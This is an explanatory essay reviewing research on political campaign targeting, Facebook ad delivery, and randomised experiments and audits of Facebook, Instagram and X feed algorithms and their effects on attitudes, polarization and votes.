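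Neither study measures the effect of campaigns choosing whom to contact, because the experimenters picked people at random. Infrequent voters on their lists were as likely to get a postcard as anyone else. In the invented example, nobody calls the second group, and its share of the two groups' votes falls from 45 percent to under 44. Contact can therefore make an electorate less equal when campaigns contact only some people, even though it can make the electorate more equal when everyone is contacted.

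### Whom campaigns leave out

In *Voter Data, Democratic Inequality, and the Risk of Political Violence*, Ross and Spencer (2024) use surveys that asked Americans whether a campaign had contacted them. From the late 1970s to the early 1990s, the richest fifth were about 15 percentage points more likely to report contact than the poorest fifth. The gap was 16 points in 2006, 27 in 2010, 28 in 2014 and 20 in 2016. Ross and Spencer attribute the 2016 drop to Donald Trump's efforts to mobilise less wealthy voters.

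They suspect the voter files contributed to the rise. A 2002 federal law led states to put their registration records into central computer systems, and most states then gave campaigns each person's voting history. Poor people vote less often, so models based on that history rank them lower. Someone who misses one election because she is ill or can't leave work also looks like a poor prospect in the next.

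Sixteen states began to release voting histories in 2010, and contact with poor residents fell there afterwards. The timing is consistent with the release having caused the fall, but the comparison between states is weak. The sixteen states already resembled those with older disclosure laws before they changed their own, and only Nebraska and Hawaii still withheld the data, which is too few for a control group. Ross and Spencer accept that they have not shown causation.

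They nevertheless advise against simply withholding the records, because campaigns would probably predict turnout from income and education instead, and would then skip poor people who do vote. They prefer to pay for broader outreach, for example with grants to parties that raise turnout above its historical average.

### How a platform chooses within the audience

A canvasser visits the people on the campaign's list. On Facebook, the advertiser chooses a target audience and a budget, and the platform decides which members of that audience see the advertisement. Each time a user is about to see an advertisement, the platform holds an auction among all those that could reach her and favours the ones it predicts will be relevant to her. In a simplified auction that multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a response, an advertiser whose advertisement has a 1 percent chance must bid twice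 as much to match one whose advertisement has a 2 percent chance. A campaign would therefore pay more to reach people who seem unlikely to agree with it.

In *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested this by spending about $13,700 on their own political advertisements. They ran Democratic, Republican and neutral advertisements at the same time, with the same budgets and targeting. Democrats made up more than 65 percent of the registered voters who saw the Democratic advertisements, under 40 percent of those who saw the Republican ones and 47 percent of those who saw the neutral ones.

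They also targeted people whom Facebook itself had classified as conservative. On the first day, an advertisement for Bernie Sanders reached 4,772 of them and one for Trump reached 7,588. A thousand showings cost $15.39 for Sanders, 40 percent more than the $10.98 for Trump. Among liberal users, Sanders had the advantage.

Ali and colleagues tested whether the skew came from users' reactions, such as conservatives ignoring the Sanders advertisement until Facebook stopped showing it to them. They ran advertisements that looked identical and neutral to users, but that Facebook's software would treat as linking to a particular candidate's website. The skew remained, so Facebook was at least partly predicting who would be interested before anyone had responded. People it left out had no chance to prove the prediction wrong by responding to the advertisement.

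The skew did not appear when the researchers targeted people who had donated to campaigns, and it was strongest for small budgets. The test covered only the researchers' own advertisements and is now seven years old. It does expose a problem with making campaigns target more broadly, because a broader audience leaves the platform more of the choice about who sees an advertisement. An advertiser might not notice the skew, since Facebook's reports did not give a breakdown by party.

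### Whether targeting changes votes

The British consultancy Cambridge Analytica advertised that it held thousands of pieces of data on every American adult and could use them to predict people's personalities and tailor messages to them. In 2018 it became the centre of a scandal over the personal data of 87 million Facebook users, most of them American, and it soon closed. US regulators later fined Facebook $5 billion, according to Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes*.

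Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began investigating political uses of personal data in 2017 and reported its last findings to Parliament in a letter of October 2, 2020 (ICO (2020)). The commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, found no further evidence to change her view that Cambridge Analytica had not been involved in the Brexit referendum campaign, but she criticised the firm's "poor data practices", as quoted in City AM's *Cambridge Analytica did not misuse data to influence Brexit, watchdog rules*. She described its methods as mainly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology", according to the International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020).

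That undercuts the firm's claim to a secret weapon, but it isn't evidence about votes, because an investigation of how a firm handled data doesn't measure how its advertisements affected people. The Institute's summary extends the finding of no misuse to the 2016 US election, while MediaPost's *Big Dada* reports that the regulator never examined the firm's role in that election. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), a former member of the parliamentary committee complained that the letter was too narrow and pointed to a television report that Trump's campaign had tried to deter Black Americans from voting.

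In a hypothetical calculation by Nickerson and Rogers, a campaign in a state with 8.5 million voters can afford to contact a fifth of them, and its message wins over 2 percent of an average audience. Contacting people at random gains 34,000 votes. If a responsiveness score can find the fifth who are three times as persuadable as average, the campaign gains 102,000. But the score only multiplies the effect of the message. An effect of 2 percentage points is at the high end of what expensive campaigns have achieved, and the average effect in field experiments on persuasion is close to zero. With an average effect of 0.1 points, the same score would gain only 5,100 votes.

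Tailoring might make the message itself more persuasive. In a study published in 2023, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues found that matching messages to one attribute of a person worked as well as matching them to several, according to MIT News. MIT Sloan reports that adding attributes such as age and moral values to ideology brought no further benefit. A campaign that knows which party someone prefers may therefore gain little from a personality profile.

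Language models make it easy to write a different message for every voter. Argyle and colleagues (2025) used one to argue against people's existing views in two online survey experiments that compared four persuasive strategies. Easier writing removes an obstacle to microtargeting, but it doesn't give a campaign a reason to target voters by several attributes if one works as well.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, run with researchers at Meta, that removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. The experiment covered 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, polarization, political knowledge or donations, overall or among Democrats and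 Republicans separately.

One likely reason is that campaigns were mostly not trying to convert anyone. Most of the presidential advertisements went to the party's own supporters, and requests for money were the most common kind. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) similarly conclude that even large digital campaigns probably have only modest effects on which side's supporters turn out.

The experiment found no detectable effect, but an effect too small for it to detect could still matter in a close race. A research brief from the Cato Institute puts the upper limit at 30 net votes for each additional $1,000 that a party spends, compared with an estimated 6 votes for television. If returns did not diminish, $1 million could gain up to 30,000 votes, almost three times the margin by which Hillary Clinton lost Michigan in 2016, though the true number could also be zero. The experiment is much stronger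 evidence against the mass manipulation that Cambridge Analytica seemed to promise than against a useful return on a cheap advertisement.

### Persuasion or neglect

The evidence for unequal attention is stronger than the evidence for persuasion by targeted advertising. Surveys show that campaigns are much more likely to contact some people than others, and randomised experiments show that contact raises turnout. Researchers have looked for persuasion by targeted advertising in samples of tens of thousands and have not found it.

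But the harm from unequal attention is probably modest too. In 2020, 53 percent of citizens with family incomes below $30,000 reported voting, compared with 83 percent of those with incomes above $100,000. Contact raised turnout by an average of 3.3 points across Fowler's 26 treatments, so a 27-point contact gap would account for about 0.9 points of this 30-point turnout gap. It would account for about 2 points if contact instead added the 7 to 8 points that Enos and Fowler estimated for the most heavily targeted states in 2012. Habit could add somewhat more over several elections. But according to Ross and Spencer, the turnout gap has stayed near 30 points for half a century, so it did not visibly widen when the contact gap nearly doubled.

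A campaign could call a random selection of the people it normally skips to find out whether its scores are lowering their turnout. To detect an effect of 3 percentage points reliably, it would need to call roughly 4,500 people and leave another 4,500 uncalled for comparison. A presidential campaign could afford this, but most candidates for a state legislature could not.

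## Randomised experiments on social-media feeds

Most campaigns can't afford an experiment on 9,000 voters, but a social-media company can change the feeds of tens of thousands of users with new code. Meta and a group of academics did this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. They greatly changed what people saw and found almost no effect on political attitudes. Other researchers have since run experiments on X without the company's help, and they did find effects.

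### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

The academics recruited users through survey invitations at the top of their feeds, changed the feeds of randomly selected participants for three months from late September, and surveyed all participants again after the election. Allcott and colleagues disclose in their paper on the project's advertising experiment that Meta paid the costs. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) states that the academics took no money from Meta, had the final say over the analysis, and could publish whatever they found.

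In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, and those users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, the share of posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 percent, and the share from sources on the other side fell from 20.7 to 18.7 percent, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Uncivil content fell by almost half, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Facebook's algorithm had apparently been showing users more uncivil content, and less from untrustworthy sources, than a chronological feed would.

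None of this significantly changed people's political knowledge, their positions on issues or their affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other. This is a little hard to interpret because the switch changed both the content of the feed and the time people spent on it. A feed with worse content could leave attitudes unchanged if people also read less of it.

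In another experiment, the researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of about 23,000 (Princeton SPIA, 2023) Facebook users. Political news fell by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 percent, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. People also clicked and reacted less. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions, but participants knew less about the news, so the surveys could detect a change in what people learned from their feeds.

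Nyhan's experiment tested echo chambers more directly. Facebook's software estimated whether each of 23,377 participants was liberal or conservative, and did the same for their friends and for the audiences of pages and groups. For a random half of the participants, the researchers then lowered the ranking of all content from sources on the participant's own side. The average participant saw 143 posts a day from like-minded sources out of 267 in the control group, and 92 out of 255 in the treatment group. Posts from the other side rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 percent of the feed, since most people follow few such sources, and posts from politically mixed sources made up the rest of the difference.

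People in the treatment group saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely to react to each one. Nyhan and colleagues take this as a sign that an algorithm can't fully counteract people's taste for congenial content. The ranking may also have contributed, because pushing like-minded posts down leaves the ones people are predicted to like most. Either way, a model trained on these reactions could learn to rank like-minded posts higher again.

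The researchers had registered eight attitude measures in advance, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims about the election. None changed measurably, and the results rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically differ from the average, and a shift of 0.12 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For seven of the eight measures, the estimate was within 0.03 standard deviations of zero.

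One likely reason is that few Facebook posts are about politics. In 2020, political posts made up 6.9 percent of the median US user's feed. If the 51 like-minded posts that disappeared each day were political in the same proportion, only three or four of them were about politics. Uncivil posts fell by just over one a day. The experiment therefore tested only a small reduction in political hostility, even though it greatly changed whose posts people saw.

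According to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), about 23 percent of Facebook accounts received nearly 80 percent of all content from untrustworthy sources. Such sources supplied most of the political and social posts that the most exposed 2.5 percent saw from pages and groups. An average over all users could hide an effect on these heavily exposed users. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* reports an experiment that cut exposure to such sources by about 70 percent and found no measurable change in attitudes, even among heavy consumers, although UTS points out that the estimates for that group are less precise.

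### Meta's emergency changes

Meta changed Facebook's ranking during the study, as part of emergency measures to limit misinformation around the election. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues objected that the algorithmic feed in the experiments was therefore not the one people normally had. Citing the letter, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) warn in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that a platform can alter its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing.

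The objection matters most for the chronological-feed experiment. If the emergency measures removed unreliable posts from the algorithmic feed but not from the chronological one, the experiment overstated how well Facebook's usual algorithm filters out misinformation. It may also have missed an effect on attitudes, because it compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm. In the experiments on reshares and like-minded sources, both groups kept an algorithmic feed, so the emergency measures should have affected them about equally. Those comparisons remain fair, although the results might have differed in an ordinary month.

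The published findings still hold for the ranking that Meta used during the 2020 election, but they can't support the broader claim that Facebook's algorithm has no political effects. They couldn't have supported that claim even without the emergency measures, because every participant had already been using Facebook, many of them for years.

### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues tested what happens when people start using an algorithmic feed and when they stop. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the algorithmic "For You" tab and the chronological "Following" tab. The polling company YouGov recruited active US users, 76 percent of whom were on the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The researchers, who had no help from X, randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had been using, and paid them a few dollars to stay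 on it for about seven weeks. In the final survey, 4,965 people answered questions about politics.

The table gives the results for four groups. "Priorities" is the average share of a person's chosen policy priorities that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other figures are percentages of people.

| Feed before → feed during the study | Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky view |
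|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 37.8 | 19.6 | 33.4 |
| Chronological → algorithmic | 42.5 | 25.2 | 40.9 |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 43.3 | 23.4 | 41.0 |
| Algorithmic → chronological | 44.3 | 22.4 | 40.2 |

Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities, 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). People who switched to the algorithm were also less likely to cut down their use of X.

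Switching the algorithm off did not measurably change these attitudes. The combined index moved 0.017 standard deviations, still in a conservative direction, with a margin of error of roughly 0.045. This estimate is more precise than the one for switching the algorithm on, because about three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one. A return to more liberal views as large as the original shift would have been easy to detect.

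Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks, but that opinions on a war or a court case are easier to change. When they split the sample by party, the shift in opinion came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, though the sample is too small for a reliable comparison.

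### Why switching off may change nothing

The researchers attribute this effect to the algorithm changing whom people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The algorithmic feed contained about 20 percent more conservative posts and 3 percent more liberal posts than the chronological one. It also showed 27 percent more posts by political activists and 58 percent fewer by news organisations. People whom the researchers moved to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists but not liberal ones.

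Following someone new also changes a person's chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds of people who had used the algorithmic feed for seven weeks with those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60 percent, higher in the first group, which implies about 24 percent of the feed compared with 15 percent. People who switched the algorithm off would therefore still see the activists they had found through it and followed.

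A test that switches an algorithm off can miss its influence. The algorithm orders the posts a reader sees today, but it has also shaped the list of accounts she follows, and switching it off changes only the ordering. Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes after three months of chronological Facebook, which showed that the current ordering mattered little for people with established lists. The same people might have followed different pages and joined different groups if they had never used the algorithm. The algorithm's effect on whom people follow is presumably weaker on Facebook than on X, because many Facebook connections are friends and relatives whom people know from elsewhere.

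This is also evidence of a feedback loop that continues after the model that started it is removed. The algorithm's choice of posts changes which accounts a reader follows, and so which posts are available for her next feed. The basic theory of performative prediction leaves out such after-effects. In this experiment the chronological feed showed different posts to people with different histories, so dropping the algorithm would not return a platform to its earlier state.

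The table gives some support to this explanation, since after seven weeks on the algorithm, former chronological users had roughly the same opinions as long-standing users of the algorithmic feed. But nobody assigned people to the feed they had before the study, so the resemblance could be a coincidence. The experiment shows that the new accounts would have stayed in people's feeds, but it can't show whether the new opinions would have lasted, because no group switched the algorithm on and then off again. A longer study could test this by moving people who had switched to the algorithm back to the chronological feed and surveying them a few months later.

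### How far the result can be trusted

The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on comes from 1,206 people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment. They were slightly older than the other participants, and more of them had been to college and used X for hard news. The effects of switching the algorithm on and off still differed after weighting the two groups to have the same characteristics. The researchers acknowledge that they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might lead someone both to avoid an algorithm and to react strongly to it. The data on followed accounts are more limited, because only 556 of the chronological users shared them.

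People who had turned off the default feed had probably used it at some point. If the algorithm's influence lasts, it should already have affected them somewhat, yet seven weeks were enough to influence them again. The algorithm may have changed after they turned it off, since Elon Musk had bought the company the previous autumn. They may also never have used the default feed for long.

Participants also knew which feed they were using, so a belief that Musk's algorithm favoured conservatives might have influenced some people's survey answers, though it is hard to see why this would affect only people who switched to the algorithm.

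X has since replaced much of its ranking system, so the size and direction of the effect could be different now. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes whatever political content engages people most, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be conservative. In another country the same method might favour the left. His explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish it from a deliberate preference by the owner, because either would produce the same feed.

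### Reranking hostile posts

An algorithmic feed differs from a chronological one in many ways, so comparing them doesn't reveal which posts influence people. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; later version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the position of only one kind of post. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed on X and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. If a post had at least four, the software treated it as hostile and could move it up or down before the participant saw the feed.

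In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. Their feeds were left unchanged for the first three days, and over the next week the researchers ran two experiments. In one, with 727 people, they moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, and that group saw 91 percent fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, they added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23 percent.

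Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts finished 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more finished 2.5 degrees colder. In surveys within the feed, anger also changed by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4, but these effects were gone by the end of the study.

The confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first result and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the second, so the true effects could be very small. A fluke is less likely because the two opposite changes moved feelings in opposite directions and because 74 percent of participants noticed no effect on their feeds. Piccardi and colleagues equate the shifts with about three years of rising hostility between American partisans. That comparison gives a sense of scale, but it may overstate a change that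 they measured only one day after the experiment ended.

These people saw much more political hostility than Facebook users did in 2020. They viewed an average of 158 posts a day, and about a tenth of their feeds was hostile by the researchers' definition, so the treatment removed roughly 15 hostile posts a day. Nyhan's treatment removed about one uncivil post a day. The two classifiers measure different things, and Piccardi's team had excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5 percent political. Even so, the difference in the number of posts removed probably explains much of why one experiment found an effect and the other didn't.

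The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46 percent of what they saw, compared with 0.74 percent in the control group. People who saw more hostile posts reposted more. Both differences suggest that hostile content increases engagement, and a larger study might have confirmed this.

### Five algorithms over six months

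Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same technique on a larger scale in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They invited researchers to propose ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political opponents, and a panel judged the entries. They tested three of the entries and two algorithms of their own on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking.

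Both of the team's own algorithms moved up posts and comments in which a classifier detected qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one also moved insults and moral outrage down. One of the competition entries replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Another replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes, for example by showing a liberal taking a conservative position. The last added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political views.

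Taken together, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, because they felt both warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Two of the algorithms had significant effects individually, of about 0.04 standard deviations each. One added news, and the other promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. People also became slightly more trusting in general, but the researchers found no effect on support for political violence, empathy with opponents or well-being. Surprisingly, there was also no measurable effect on knowledge of the news, even after months of extra news.

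An effect of 0.027 is less than a quarter of the size that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out across all their measures. It is also statistically fragile, because the researchers tested ten main outcomes and the polarization result only just passed the usual significance threshold. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although dropout was no higher under the new algorithms than in the control group. In the result's favour, all five algorithms moved polarization in the same direction, and a much shorter experiment had found a similar shift in feelings.

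The effects on use of the platforms were tiny. Daily time fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. If X's algorithm were already the best possible one for holding people's attention, outsiders should not have been able to increase the time that people spent there. Stray and colleagues conclude that a healthier feed need not be bad for business. But participants also reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, mainly under the algorithm that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. Both inserted posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow. A company might reasonably worry that users who enjoy a site less will eventually leave, even if they haven't done so after a few months. (Whether platforms should adopt such rankings as a safeguard is a separate matter.)

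### Networks, authors and votes

All these experiments changed the feeds of only a tiny fraction of each platform's users. A participant who felt warmer towards her opponents might have written friendlier posts, but most of her friends' feeds and most of the posts she read were unchanged. If a platform changed everyone's feed, the effects could build on one another. For example, if each degree of warmth a reader gained made her posts friendly enough to add 0.2 degrees among the people who read them, an initial shift of 1.5 degrees would grow to 1.5/(1 − 0.2), or about 1.9 degrees. The 0.2 is an assumption, since nobody has measured this effect. Stray and colleagues expect such effects to help, but the effects could also be close to zero.

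Politicians and professional creators had no reason to adapt either. Someone with a million followers would not notice that the browser extensions had moved her angriest posts down in a few dozen followers' feeds. If X moved them down in everyone's feed, those posts would lose much of their audience, and she might change her tone or find a kind of provocation that the classifier missed. Evidence on how ranking affects what people post has to come from other kinds of research.

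The platforms' models hardly changed in response to the experiments. X trains its ranking model on the behaviour of all its users, so the altered clicks of a few thousand participants would have little effect on it. A platform-wide change would also alter the training data, and retraining might then strengthen the change or undo it. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to a different feed, but not how the model would change when retrained on those responses.

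Effects on votes are mostly unknown. Engadget's *New research shows how Meta's algorithms shaped users' 2020 election feeds* reports that Guess and colleagues found no detectable change in offline behaviour. Nyhan and colleagues designed their study to detect a change of about 1.6 percentage points in vote choice among likely voters. Gauthier's experiment took place in a year without a national election, and Piccardi's ended more than two months before one. The strongest evidence of an effect on votes comes from a study that paid people to leave Facebook before the 2020 election. According to Gauthier and colleagues, leaving reduced participants' reported support for Trump, but the result did not reach the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

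About 21 percent of American adults use X, according to a survey cited by Science Media Centre Spain. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else and the algorithm persuaded 1 percent of them to switch from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by about 0.4 percentage points, roughly twice the margin in Michigan in 2016. Researchers would need roughly 39,000 people in each group to reliably detect a change of 1 percentage point in vote choice, or fewer if they already knew most participants' preferences. Gauthier's experiment had 4,965 people in total, and Stray's had 9,386 across six groups.

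## Audits of live platforms and the effect of ranking on what people post

In an audit, researchers record what a platform's algorithm shows people and compare it with what they would otherwise have seen. This takes far fewer people than an experiment large enough to detect a small change in votes, which would need almost 80,000. Audits don't directly measure readers' attitudes, but outsiders can usually do them without the company's permission, and they can do them during an election.

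### How an audit works

Researchers can create their own accounts, choose whom these accounts follow and use software to record the posts that appear. If two groups of accounts differ only in whom they follow, a lasting difference between their feeds must come from that. But these accounts don't react to posts as people do, so their feeds may not resemble any real person's. Volunteers can instead install a browser extension that records what they see, or donate the records that a platform holds about them. These records capture real behaviour, although volunteers may differ from other users. The platform has the most complete data, but outsiders need the company's cooperation to use it.

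Most audits report how far an algorithm "amplifies" some kind of post, which means little without a baseline. *Scrolling towards the ballot box* (van Eeden et al., 2026), a report the Rathenau Instituut prepared for the Dutch parliament, adopts a definition by Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Priyanjana Bengani that uses an alternative algorithm as the baseline. Amplification is the change in which posts people see under one algorithm compared with the alternative, while users' behaviour stays the same.

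Suppose a party wins 20 percent of the vote, and its supporters write 50 percent of all political posts on a platform, 60 percent of those in one reader's chronological feed, and 66 percent of those in her algorithmic feed. The algorithm then amplifies the party by a tenth relative to the chronological feed, by about a third relative to all political posts on the platform, and more than threefold relative to its share of the vote. Only the comparison with the chronological feed accounts for whom she chose to follow.

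The chronological feed is the usual baseline for audits, but it isn't neutral, because someone who posts forty times a day takes up forty places in it. It also contains only posts and reposts from accounts the reader follows, whereas in 2023 half of X's "For You" feed came from accounts the reader didn't follow. A difference between the two feeds can therefore come from how the algorithm orders posts from followed accounts or from which other accounts it adds.

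The answer can also depend on whether researchers measure the number of posts or the percentage. Twitter users with a chronological feed saw 38 percent less content a day than users with the algorithmic one. If 6 percent of posts in the chronological feed were abusive, compared with 5 percent in the algorithmic feed, someone who saw 100 posts a day on the algorithmic feed would see 5 abusive ones, while someone on the chronological feed would see 3 or 4 among 62 posts. In a 2023 study of Twitter, Bandy and Lazovich found that the algorithm did lower the rate of abusive posts while raising the number users saw.

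### Which side gains

Twitter ran the largest political audit itself. When it introduced ranking in 2016, it left a random group of users on the chronological feed. Ferenc Huszár, Moritz Hardt and colleagues used this group in a 2022 study of about two million users in seven countries. In every country except Germany, the algorithm boosted politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the mainstream left. In Canada, it raised the reach of Conservatives' tweets by 167 percent and of Liberals' tweets by 43 percent. The study found no evidence that the algorithm favoured extreme parties over moderate ones.

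The two groups had used different feeds for years, and may have followed different accounts and clicked on different things as a result. Huszár's comparison therefore includes any such changes in users' behaviour, which Thorburn's definition of amplification excludes.

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, audited Twitter from outside during the US midterms of November 2022, just after Elon Musk bought the company. They created 20 accounts, each following one Senate candidate at first. Software then had the accounts follow as many as a dozen more people a day, picked either from Twitter's suggestions or from users retweeted by people the accounts already followed. Twitter restricted two of the accounts. The other 18 logged in twice a day for over three weeks and recorded the first 50 tweets in each feed,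 about 90,500 in all.

On a scale from −1 for authors on the left to 1 for authors on the right, the algorithm moved the average author in a feed about 0.12 to the right. Having a right-leaning network instead of a left-leaning one moved the average by 1.54, about thirteen times as much. Even the small shift is ambiguous for accounts with left-leaning networks, because the algorithm showed them fewer posts about the election (25 percent instead of 31) and apolitical posts pull the average towards zero. For accounts with mixed or right-leaning networks, the average did move further from the centre.

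Accounts with right-leaning networks encountered a false or unsupported rumour about the election in 34 of 240 visits to the chronological feed and 68 of 240 visits to the algorithmic one. The difference is large, but it comes from only five accounts.

In Duskin's figures, accounts with left-leaning networks saw fewer links to unreliable websites in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, but those links made up a larger share of all the links they saw. Links to unreliable sites appeared in 0.1 percent of tweets in the algorithmic feed and 0.7 percent in the chronological feed, because the algorithm removed nearly all links of any kind. Among the links that remained, 9 percent led to unreliable sites, compared with 3.8 percent in the chronological feed.

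By February 2023, right-leaning accounts were also gaining visibility among real users. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues analysed pairs of chronological and algorithmic feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones and counted how many of the 376 saw each account. Musk appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 algorithmic ones. The count for the right-wing activist Jack Posobiec rose from 31 to 63, while the count for *The New York Times* fell from 56 to 23. Right-leaning accounts gained even in Democrats' feeds.

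This advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics of each account, including how many of its tweets stirred up conflict and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it. They conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained because they posted more agitating content and were closer to Musk, not because of their politics as such.

The figures don't fully support that conclusion. After the same adjustments, left-leaning accounts still lost visibility compared with neutral ones. Musk had also interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, compared with 48 expected by chance, so an algorithm that favoured accounts connected to him would in practice favour the right. The algorithm may also have influenced which accounts he interacted with, since he presumably discovered some of them in his own algorithmic feed.

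The rightward lean on X continued into the 2024 presidential election. Ex and colleagues describe an audit with 120 test accounts, in which the accounts that followed nobody received more right-wing than left-wing recommendations.

Before the German federal election of February 2025, the campaign group Global Witness created three test accounts on each of several platforms and had them follow the four largest parties and their leaders. Of the political posts recommended from accounts they did not follow, 78 percent on TikTok and 64 percent on X supported the far-right AfD. The AfD was polling at about 20 percent, but that is a poor baseline, because a feed that chose political posts at random would also show mostly AfD posts if the party's supporters wrote most of them. Researchers at the University of Potsdam collected a far larger sample, of more than 500,000 videos that TikTok recommended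 to 78 test accounts during this election and the state elections of 2024. Ex and colleagues include it in their evidence that right-wing content appears to gain more.

Not every audit found that ranking favored the right. Huszár's did not in Germany, and Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues reported in 2023 that YouTube's recommendations leaned left in the United States. Results for politicians on Twitter also differ. Their share of tweets was higher in the algorithmic feed in Duskin's audit (5.4 percent compared with 2.9), while official government accounts lost visibility in Efstratiou's. This is partly because Duskin counted candidates in the middle of a campaign and Efstratiou counted accounts such as the White House's.

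Much of the rest probably comes from differences in what people were posting, as Quattrociocchi's explanation of X's conservative lean would imply. Deliberate favouritism could also explain the results from X after 2022, and comparing two feeds can't rule it out.

### When an argument counts as interest

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined how a model might learn to show people posts they object to. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. A browser extension recorded the users' feeds, and a language model identified the values each post expressed. The researchers looked only at posts from accounts the users followed, which removed the effect of posts the algorithm adds from strangers.

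The researchers compared people's values with those expressed in posts using rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if one reverses the other. The values in posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with people's own. But the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly above zero for Republicans.

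People mostly liked and reposted posts that agreed with their values, but their replies had almost no correlation with agreement (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). In the weights that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like (13.5 versus 0.5), so a 2 percent chance of an angry reply added as much to a post's score as a 54 percent chance of a like. If a Democrat replies to posts that offend her, the model will predict more replies to such posts and show her more of them, and her further replies will confirm the prediction.

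The evidence for this loop is thin. It comes from only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people to posts with identified values. Replies made up 6.8 percent of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism still needs a causal test. They also measured a clash of values, not hostility. Stanford HAI's own summary, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), makes the finding sound stronger by stating that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The study found the opposite for likes and reposts, which were the great majority of engagement.

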